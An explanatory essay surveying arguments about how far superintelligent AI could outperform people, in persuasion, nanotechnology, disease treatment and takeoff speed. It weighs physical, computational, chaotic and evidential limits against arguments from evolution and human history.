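# The limits of superintelligence: persuasion, nanotechnology, curing disease and the speed of AI takeoff

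## What is claimed for superintelligence, and what would count as evidence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) established the word's usual meaning, applied it to any intellect that greatly outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every human player does not meet this definition because it can only play chess.

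Bostrom does not specify which people the AI has to outperform. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, sets the bar at large groups of experts. It first defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform a hypothetical team of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It has to do this on virtually every task, in about a tenth of the time. The team is limited to 2010 technology because with newer tools it might build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem. This stricter bar suits a discussion of limits because an AI that outperformed any individual scientist could still do worse than a well-run laboratory.

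Genewein and colleagues regard current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count even as AGI. The achievements they list include a proof of finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The argument over superintelligence is largely about whether AI could gain similar leads over humans outside mathematics and programming, in persuading people, building machines and treating disease.

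### Faster, more numerous, better

Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the third chapter of his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

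An AI could do far more work than a person by running faster or in many copies, without understanding the work any better. Suppose an AI has exactly the ability of one competent lawyer and has to check 10,000 contracts, each of which would take the lawyer an hour. At human speed, one copy would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of office time. At a hundred times human speed, it would take 100 hours. A thousand copies at human speed would take ten hours, and a thousand copies at a hundred times human speed would take six minutes.

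Plenty of work can't be split into separate jobs as easily as contracts can. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a single fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. Extra speed also doesn't help with a problem that the lawyer could never have solved, given any amount of time.

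AI has a large advantage in numbers because anyone with enough computers can copy it exactly, memories included. Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate how many copies there could be. Over the past decade, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. Together, these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 each year, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, enough to run 10 billion instances for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. The projection assumes that all three trends continue, but not that any single copy gets smarter.

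Some people who expect enormous effects from AI don't expect them to come from the quality of its intelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "powerful AI" rather than superintelligence. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world may limit it. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In an interview quoted in the forum post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million such geniuses.

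### Ceilings and bottlenecks

The ceiling of a task is the best performance any intelligence could achieve with the information and resources available. Headroom is the gap between that ceiling and the best that people have managed. In noughts and crosses, a careful player can always force a draw, so the headroom is zero and even a superintelligence could not beat that player. In other tasks, the ceiling may be low because of irreducible error, the error that even a perfect reasoner would make when the outcome is partly random or needed information is missing. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by Noahpinion, suggests that headroom is generally low. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which eventually reaches a limit, rather than to making a tower taller.

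A bottleneck is an input that limits the pace of a process however plentiful the other inputs are. In an excerpt posted on Marginal Revolution as *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots won't help much. He proposes applying the same reasoning to intelligence by asking how much faster or better a task gets done when intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence.

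People often run these two objections together, but they have different consequences. An air force that is short of planes faces a bottleneck, which it can remove by buying more. Noughts and crosses has a true ceiling, because no player can beat correct play. Amodei expects intelligence to be heavily bottlenecked at first and then increasingly to get around the obstacles. Some readers thought even this too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way around a given bottleneck when AIs would be putting in many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has spent on any topic. That is a fair question about bottlenecks, but extra intellectual labour would not help against a true ceiling.

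### The three claims

The claim about persuasion comes in a mild form and an extreme one. In a post quoted by *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expects AI to be superhuman at persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence. Taken literally, this means only that an AI would be more persuasive than the best human persuaders. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes the extreme form, in which much more advanced systems might reliably convince most people of any viewpoint within a single conversation. This is a far stronger claim, since an AI could outsell the best salesperson and still fail to talk most people out of their religion in one conversation.

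A low ceiling on persuasion would mean that beyond a certain point, people resist no matter what anyone says. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict something close to this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, because human performance is already near the limit. If there were a bottleneck instead, a skilled persuader would lack an audience, the audience's trust, or enough of its time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) mentions safeguards and jurisdictional barriers as frictions that could reduce the effect of AI persuasion on the population. Such frictions limit how many people a persuader reaches without reducing its skill.

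Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed manufacture of machines and materials by placing atoms or small molecules at chosen positions. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* traces the concept to K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which imagined tiny mobile "assemblers" able to build almost anything that natural law permits. Much of what laboratories now call nanotechnology, such as carbon nanotubes or folded DNA, does not qualify because it does not allow programmable manufacture of large objects. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), expects molecular nanotechnology or something equally dramatic a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AIs begins inventing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone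 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that algae are already microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and that the need for physical experiments would probably not slow a superintelligence much.

Algae prove that such a factory can exist, but not that one can make arbitrary products. Chemistry might impose a low ceiling here by not allowing general-purpose assemblers much more versatile than living cells. If the obstacle is instead a bottleneck, assemblers are possible, but developing them requires a long series of experiments, each of which needs instruments that the previous one helped to build.

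The best-known prediction about disease is Amodei's. As Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes it, AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and he imagines that this would make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminate most cancers. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's core AI work and founded the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, told Garfinkle (2026), in *The pioneer behind Google Gemini is tackling an even bigger challenge*, that "a solution to all disease" could come over the next 10 to 20 years. By "solution" he means a repeatable process for designing treatments as they are needed. He avoids the word "cure" and does not promise that nobody will fall ill.

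Even a superintelligence might be able to do much more for some diseases than for others. No drug can restore a memory if the brain cells that held it are gone and no record of it survives. Fiona Marshall, president of biomedical research at the drug company Novartis, told Garfinkle she thinks AI could bring the average time for discovery and trials down to about five years. She cannot see it falling much further, "because you've still got human biology and safety" to test in people. Her objection allows for an eventual treatment for every disease, but is hard to reconcile with having them all in five years.

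### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence and its effects on the world. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, while a slow one brings years of visible change before superintelligence arrives. The mechanism usually proposed for a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

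How far AI capability can go and how quickly it gets there are separate questions, and Genewein and colleagues ask them separately. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* notes that progress could slow long before it reached physical limits, for example because of diminishing returns or regulation. An AI might also improve very quickly without ending up far ahead of people, as it would if it went from beginner to perfect play in a second at a game where perfect play is only slightly better than how people already play.

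AI and the world need not change at the same pace. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds it plausible that automated AI research would make AIs vastly better very quickly, but thinks almost nobody has worked out how hard the promised technologies are to build. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but still expect the effects to spread over decades, as those of electricity and computers did, because organisations have to find uses for a new technology and then adapt to it. They say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

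### Evidence about a system that does not exist

Nobody can run tests on a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests starting with a weaker system that is easier to picture, such as a billion AIs each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If an analysis showed that these could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones surely could too. If it showed that they would fail, a smarter system might still succeed, but the analysis would show what that system would have to be better at.

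The available evidence is of several kinds, and most of it is lopsided in a similar way.

- Theory, from physics and the mathematics of computation, can rule a feat out for every possible mind. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) adds that, since known physical laws would bind a superintelligence too, its inventions may look familiar rather than alien. But theory seldom settles a concrete case. Genewein and colleagues list the fundamental limits on ASI and then concede that these do not easily show whether it could "cure" ageing.
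- Measured performance can prove that people were below the ceiling. Once an AI beats the best human at a task, headroom existed there. The score doesn't reveal how much remains, and it may not carry over to other work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that results on professional exams do not even predict whether AI will replace the professionals.
- Controlled experiments isolate cause and effect, for instance by comparing AI with expert human persuaders. They cover only the stakes that researchers can ethically impose. In one evaluation that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the costly choice was to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which is a long way from acting dangerously.
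- Design studies work out on paper whether a machine could function. Epoch AI points to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space. It also admits to having picked successes. A good design study establishes that a path exists and says little about the date.
- Laboratory results are the surest proof that a particular step works. Failure in a laboratory is much weaker evidence, because a more capable experimenter might have tried something else.
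- Clinical records capture the whole process, including the parts that nobody can simulate. Garfinkle reports a cost of more than $2 billion and a decade or more for a typical new drug, with a historical failure rate in trials of at least 90%. These figures describe drugs that people designed, mostly without much help from AI, so they measure the bottleneck better than they measure what a superintelligence would put through it.
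- Growth models show what follows from stated assumptions about feedback and diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues warn that the outcome depends on the difference between an accelerating and a decelerating trend, which is hard to measure early on, and that self-improving AI has no historical precedent on which to fit a model.
- Expert forecasts record what informed people believe, and the exact question matters a great deal. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the question defined parity as performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

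## Limits set by physics, computation and missing information

Some limits would apply to any intelligence, whatever it runs on. Genewein and colleagues sort them into six groups: fundamental physics, the pace of real time, the difficulty of manipulating matter, ignorance of the world's exact state, the complexity of computation, and logic. Some are far more restrictive than others. Computers could become many thousands of times more energy-efficient before reaching the physical minimum, but chaos can make a weather forecast useless within weeks.

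### Energy, time and matter

According to Landauer's principle, whenever a computer erases a bit, the smallest unit of information, it must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at this minimum would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

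Brains and chips seem to do far less with their energy than that. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would probably be enough to match what the brain does. If the true figure is 10¹⁵, each operation in the brain uses as much energy as 7 million erasures. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, also performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it draws 700 watts, so each operation uses as much energy as 240 million erasures. An operation involves many bits, so the minimum energy for one is more than a single erasure. But even if the minimum were a thousand erasures, the chip would be using over 200,000 times that much.

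The principle applies only to operations that lose information, so a computer that erased less could use less energy. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) uses it to derive a general cap on how complex a mental step an agent can take without overheating. Some such cap must exist, but these figures suggest it is a long way off. Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation, about 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of matter, is even further off.

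The speed of light would limit an AI sooner, because a signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to get halfway round the Earth. A chip running at two billion cycles a second completes more than 100 million cycles in that time. Copies of an AI on different continents could share their results, but they couldn't work together as closely as the parts of a single chip do.

For most practical purposes, real time is a worse obstacle than any of these limits. Genewein and colleagues note that an experiment has to run in real time if nobody can simulate the system precisely enough, and they give weather, organisms, economies and societies as examples. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist could plan the next experiment on aging in seconds, but it would still have to wait for the mice to age. A good enough simulation would remove that wait, so the delay slows research without permanently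 limiting what it can achieve. How good a simulation can get depends partly on how precisely anyone can measure the starting conditions. Building things also takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter cannot be made with finite space and energy.

### Chaos and the forecasting horizon

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that better instruments make the initial error a thousand times smaller. A thousand is about ten doublings, so the error takes about 20 days to grow back to its old size, and the forecast stays useful for 20 days longer. Each further thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days, so making the initial error a million times smaller would extend the forecast by 40 days.

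The example's doubling time of two days is reasonable. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) finds doubling times of about 33 to 37 hours in AI weather models. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would gain about two weeks, less than in the example.

Some fluids may be worse than this, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969. The physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the argument with a weather model that divides the air into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that observations are perfect, that the boxes are the only source of error, and that forecasts are good for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes brings smaller eddies into the model, but errors in smaller eddies grow faster. If errors grow twice as fast with each halving, the first halving adds only three and a half days, and each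 later one adds half as many days as the one before. Even with infinitely small boxes, forecasts would be good for only 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) contrasts these systems with ordinary chaos, in which better measurement always extends the forecast, even if each gain requires a large improvement. If errors grow ever faster the smaller they are, no measurement short of perfect can extend the forecast past a finite horizon.

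It is less certain that the real atmosphere has such a ceiling. Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the ceiling follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, and linked the question to the Millennium Prize problem about those equations, which was then unsolved. OpenAI has since published an AI-generated blow-up proof that solves the problem, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), but the proof does not establish a finite horizon for weather forecasts.

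Vonich and Hakim (2025) pose a more direct challenge in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to "forecast" the weather of 2020, which was already on record. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts still had some skill at 33 days.

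No forecaster could have done this in 2020, since the method uses the weather it is predicting as an input. It's also unclear how much closer the adjusted starting conditions were to the real atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim fed them into a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, which suggests that many of the adjustments were compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

An AI weather model's skill at long forecasts is weak evidence about how quickly errors grow in the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that these models lack the rapid growth of very small errors that Lorenz described. They trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems, but do not reproduce the errors that come with them. The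 version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward in 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps, in which small errors grow more realistically, was skilful for only 2.0 days.

The same paper gives a good example of why limits should not be declared too early. An older estimate held that forecasting the weather from past data would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models learn from about 40 years of records and outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that looked like today, so it applied only to that method.

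### Control instead of prediction

The research group AI Impacts has used chaos theory to argue that superintelligence would face low limits in some areas. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) question the common assumption that its power would be practically unbounded. The group's *You can't predict a game of pinball* works through an example.

A ball bounces between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. If the ball arrives slightly off its intended line, it hits the curved edge at a different angle and leaves in a different direction. By the time it reaches the next disc, the error is at least 2L/R, or five, times as large. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than about the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, without making its speed less certain. After 12 bounces, even that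 error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one.

The calculation is correct, but it is a poor guide to how well people can play pinball, because good players rarely need to predict a long series of bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that returns it to them. AI Impacts describes this strategy but still concludes that chaos limits skill. In the LessWrong discussion of *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, one reviewer quoted the claim that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they get tired.

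A longer reply in that discussion argues that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. The plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds, but fast, fairly simple control systems keep it in place. Someone worried about hurricanes could try to predict them months ahead. They could instead change taxes and insurance decades ahead so that fewer people build houses on the coast, which requires no forecast of any particular storm.

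*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning. People plan successfully in a chaotic world by relying on the parts of it that are regular. A superintelligence could do little better only if people had already found nearly all of these regularities, which nobody has shown.

These replies are convincing about skill, but they don't raise the limit on prediction. Neither a person nor a superintelligence choosing the date of an outdoor wedding a year ahead could know whether it will rain, but either could hire a tent in case it does. Chaos is a serious limit for an agent that must commit early and cannot correct course, but much less so for one that can keep watching and intervening. AI Impacts also accepts that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not.

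### Hard problems and unprovable statements

Computation has limits even when no information is missing. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but no known method finds one significantly faster than trying every possible group. A fast method for this problem, or for any of tens of thousands of equivalent ones, would give a fast method for all of them. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists, and it was still open in December 2026.

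If no fast method exists for solving a problem, a superintelligence would not have one either. Suppose a problem has 100 yes-or-no choices and can only be solved by trying every combination. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ combinations a second would need about 40,000 years. Twenty more choices would make that about a million times longer, so faster hardware would soon stop being enough.

However, results of this kind are mostly worst-case bounds. They mean that every method must be slow on some inputs, which may not be inputs anyone cares about, and they usually concern exact answers. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a hard problem of this kind. But when distances behave as they do on an ordinary map, a fast method is guaranteed to find a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. Good programs come much closer in practice, so a delivery company loses very little by using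 an approximate route. Some problems are hard even to approximate. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can even roughly approximate, in every possible network, the largest group of people who are all friends with each other, though real networks may be much easier than the worst ones. Genewein and colleagues similarly note that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation than the worst case requires.

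Proved limits can also be much looser than they sound. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof about the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n × n grid of numbers by adding up many products of its entries. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, the proof shows that any calculation using only addition and multiplication needs at least 2 to the power of some constant times (log n)^(4/3) steps. This minimum eventually outgrows n², n³ and every other fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that it is still less than exponential, whereas the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps. As a rough illustration, if the unspecified constant were one, the proved minimum for n = 1,000 would be about 3 million steps, for a grid that already contains a million numbers. The best known method needs about 10³⁰¹ steps, so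 the proof does not rule out an enormous improvement.

Other limits are only assumptions and may turn out to be false. Researchers often assume that certain hard problems need exponential time in the worst case, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of this hypothesis among the results AI has recently produced.

Logic sets firmer limits. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts. Kurt Gödel had shown earlier that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. A superintelligence would face both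 limits, as people do. Neither prevents anyone from proving that a particular program will stop, so we can infer little from them about how far AI could surpass human mathematicians.

### The best possible learner

Theorists have also tried to describe the most intelligent agent possible. The Legg–Hutter measure scores an agent π by how much reward it can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate:

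Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes a 20-bit program.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible average score across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Another agent can still beat it in a particular environment. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives shorter ones a higher probability. As it observes more, it raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the observations and drops those that did not. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over time, which includes exploring when the information is likely to increase later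 reward.

This also gives an upper bound on learning from little data. Averaged in the same way, AIXI's method of prediction makes as few mistakes as any method could, but it still makes some. After seeing 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, it would strongly expect a 1, because "repeat 1, 0" is a very short program. But a longer program could produce the same six digits and then something else. Similarly, if a patient's test results fit two diseases equally well, even a perfect reasoner can only go by which disease was more likely beforehand, and it would need another test to tell them apart.

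Nobody can build AIXI, because it is incomputable. Turing showed that there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish, so there is no general way to find the shortest program that produces a given output. Computable approximations improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues say that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. They also discuss the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of success in this one. A superintelligence could fall far below AIXI and still be far above people, so the bound doesn't help much in estimating how much room for improvement there is on any actual task.

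The other limits also do not show whether particular feats are possible, as Genewein and colleagues concede for ageing, simulating a full human brain and restoring the pre-industrial climate. Repairing an ageing body would not violate thermodynamics, because the body takes in food and gives off heat. Chaos might make it impossible to predict which cell will turn cancerous, but a treatment that found and removed such cells would not need the prediction. The only limit that clearly applies to ageing is the real time that experiments take. Unless some early measurement reliably predicts lifespan, testing whether a drug lets 60-year-olds live to 120 would take 60 years. That would delay confirmation that the drug works, but it does not affect whether such a drug is possible.

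## Arguments about how much extra intelligence buys

Physics and mathematics allow minds far more intelligent than humans, but they don't show how much the extra intelligence would let such a mind do. People have mostly argued about this by analogy, and few of their arguments lead to testable predictions.

### Chimpanzees and people

The best-known argument for large returns compares people with their closest living relatives:

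1. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts.
2. People have walked on the Moon, while the survival of wild chimpanzees depends largely on what people decide.
3. Therefore a modest improvement in brains can bring a vast increase in power, and a further improvement might do so again.

Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and spent nearly all of that time hunting and gathering in small groups. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and everything from writing to spaceflight followed with brains no larger than before. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people owe their power to knowledge and tools rather than biology. In a sense, they write, people today are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors.

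Individual people can do much less without what others have taught them. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived on the local food. In a 2007 experiment led by the psychologist Esther Herrmann, children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on puzzles about space, quantity and cause, but far better at tasks such as copying a solution someone had shown them.

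The difference in brains still matters. Chimpanzees have had just as long to build up a culture like ours and have not done it, so something about human brains made it possible. But human brains may have crossed a threshold that a species crosses only once. Nobody knows of a second threshold above the human level, and if there isn't one, the next improvement in intelligence might bring a much smaller gain.

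Even if culture and numbers explain most of human success, AI is well placed to benefit from both. It can learn from almost everything people have written, and every new copy starts with all of that knowledge. The reply therefore weakens the argument that a single brilliant AI would be powerful more than the argument that a huge population of competent AIs would be.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that no single scale of intelligence makes sense across species. AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by citing a 2017 spoof, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*. In the spoof, Garfinkel and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. It is unclear whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. This is a good answer to the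 claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't show how much more a superintelligence could achieve.

### Why evolution would have stopped short

Natural selection shaped human brains for surviving and raising children as foragers. The brain had to run on the energy in a forager's diet, and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal. Foragers did not need to forecast elections precisely. It would therefore be a strange coincidence if human brains were as good as possible at forecasting, or at most other modern tasks.

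The AI Futures Project adds that even the best human performance keeps improving. The most gifted person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most gifted in a city of a million, and better tools raise the record further. The group compares calling the current leader the best possible to seeing the fastest runner reach 25 miles an hour and mistaking that for the speed of light.

One reader of the group's reply used running to argue the other side, objecting that athletes improve by smaller and smaller margins. The men's 100 metres record fell from 9.95 seconds in 1968 to 9.58 in 2009, which is less than 4% in four decades. However, that slowdown reflects the limits of human legs, which don't apply to cars. Similarly, an AI can exceed human memory and reading speed because those are limits of the brain, but the randomness of a coin toss is part of the task and would limit an AI as much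 as a person.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues from history that there is no general ceiling at the human level, because when people automate a computational task, computers usually end up far better at it than any person. This happened with board games and with predicting the shapes of proteins. These examples are some evidence for the claim, but they come from tasks with a clear score, which are also the easiest to train an AI on.

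The argument from evolution makes it very likely that most tasks leave some room to outperform people, but it doesn't indicate how much. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that people might already be at the limit in forecasting, because so little is known about where the limit lies. This makes the argument hard to refute, because finding that people are near the limit in any one task wouldn't count against it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar criticism of predictions that AI will destroy humanity.

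### Three frames of a falling apple

A better reasoner might also need less evidence. In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After a month and a half, the roughly four million bits form something like a picture from a universe with different physics. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the third, people have worked out much of the other universe's physics. The senders turn out to be rather dim beings who run our universe as a simulation, and humanity outwits them in what seems to them like three days.

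The story rests on an argument about how little evidence logic requires. According to Yudkowsky, one more bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. At that rate, 20 bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and a single photograph contains millions of bits. Einstein used far more data than this, so he was nowhere near the theoretical limit. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

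The computational physicist titotal, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, replies that hardly any of those bits have anything to do with gravity. Once 20 frames have shown that an apple accelerates steadily, the 21st adds almost nothing. The frames also lack evidence for Newton's law that all masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on them with billions of times more force.

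On video, two apples fall side by side, which looks like evidence that they don't attract each other. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the viewer would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. A constant downward force would be a much simpler explanation. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed heavy lead balls and a delicate balance shielded from draughts. General relativity is even harder to detect. One of the main clues to it was a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit.

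The article opens with pictures of an apple and some grass. Later, titotal reveals that both are computer graphics made with software that contained neither theory of gravity, so a mind that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

Yudkowsky's literal claim may still be true despite this, because he said only that the theory would be under consideration. Its equations are short, and a powerful enough reasoner might list every short theory. But a theory on an enormous list is useless without observations that distinguish it from the others, and titotal is right that the webcam would not provide them. Instead of three frames, though, a real AI would start with centuries of recorded experiments, and titotal accepts that it could draw conclusions from them much faster than people did.

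Researchers can test how much people have missed in the data they already have. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911, to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?") that early attempts at such tests have mostly failed.

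Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and prompted it with descriptions of puzzling experiments, including one on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation, but most of its output only imitated the phrasing of old books. Nick Levine and colleagues used a 1930 cut-off for their model, which sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Historical texts are often misdated, so a success in such a test could be due to later knowledge in the training data.

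The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues avoided that problem by giving a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. They hoped it would find the law of gravity, but it produced a different wrong law for each system. This is good evidence that a model can learn to fit data without finding the rule behind it. It's much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because one model's failure doesn't show that the data were insufficient. The data were sufficient here, since Newton found the law with a single planetary system.

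Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, attributes such failures to the models. He argues that language models can generalise from many examples and derive consequences from axioms, but have no way to invent the axioms, as Einstein did with very little data. If he is right about Einstein, this supports the case for large returns to intelligence, because other physicists had the same scarce evidence and most of them did not come up with the idea.

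### Feats that already exist

Yudkowsky and Soares use algae to make a simpler argument. Anything that exists is possible, and a superintelligence could presumably match what evolution, which has no foresight, has produced. Some algae are in effect solar-powered factories, only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, that copy themselves from raw materials within hours. Someone asked to imagine the smallest possible factory of this kind might picture a large building that takes weeks to copy itself, so a strong feeling that something can't be done is poor evidence that it can't.

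What we observe can also suggest that a feat is impossible. If travel much faster than light were possible, any expanding civilisation could have reached us from very far away. Yet astronomers see no sign that anyone has mined the asteroids or surrounded stars with solar panels. This fits relativity, which implies that even a superintelligence could not travel that fast. The lack of such signs is weak evidence if intelligent life is so rare that nobody else is out there, so relativity is the main reason to think such travel is impossible.

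Arguments from existing feats are prone to selection bias. It is easy to collect examples of things that sounded impossible and turned out to be real, but a fair count would also include perpetual motion machines and the many other things that really were impossible.

### Thinking without experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that progress needs only more thinking power. He objects that knowledge of the world comes from experiments, which take time no matter how clever the experimenter is. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because the answer isn't there. Titotal's apple example illustrates the same point.

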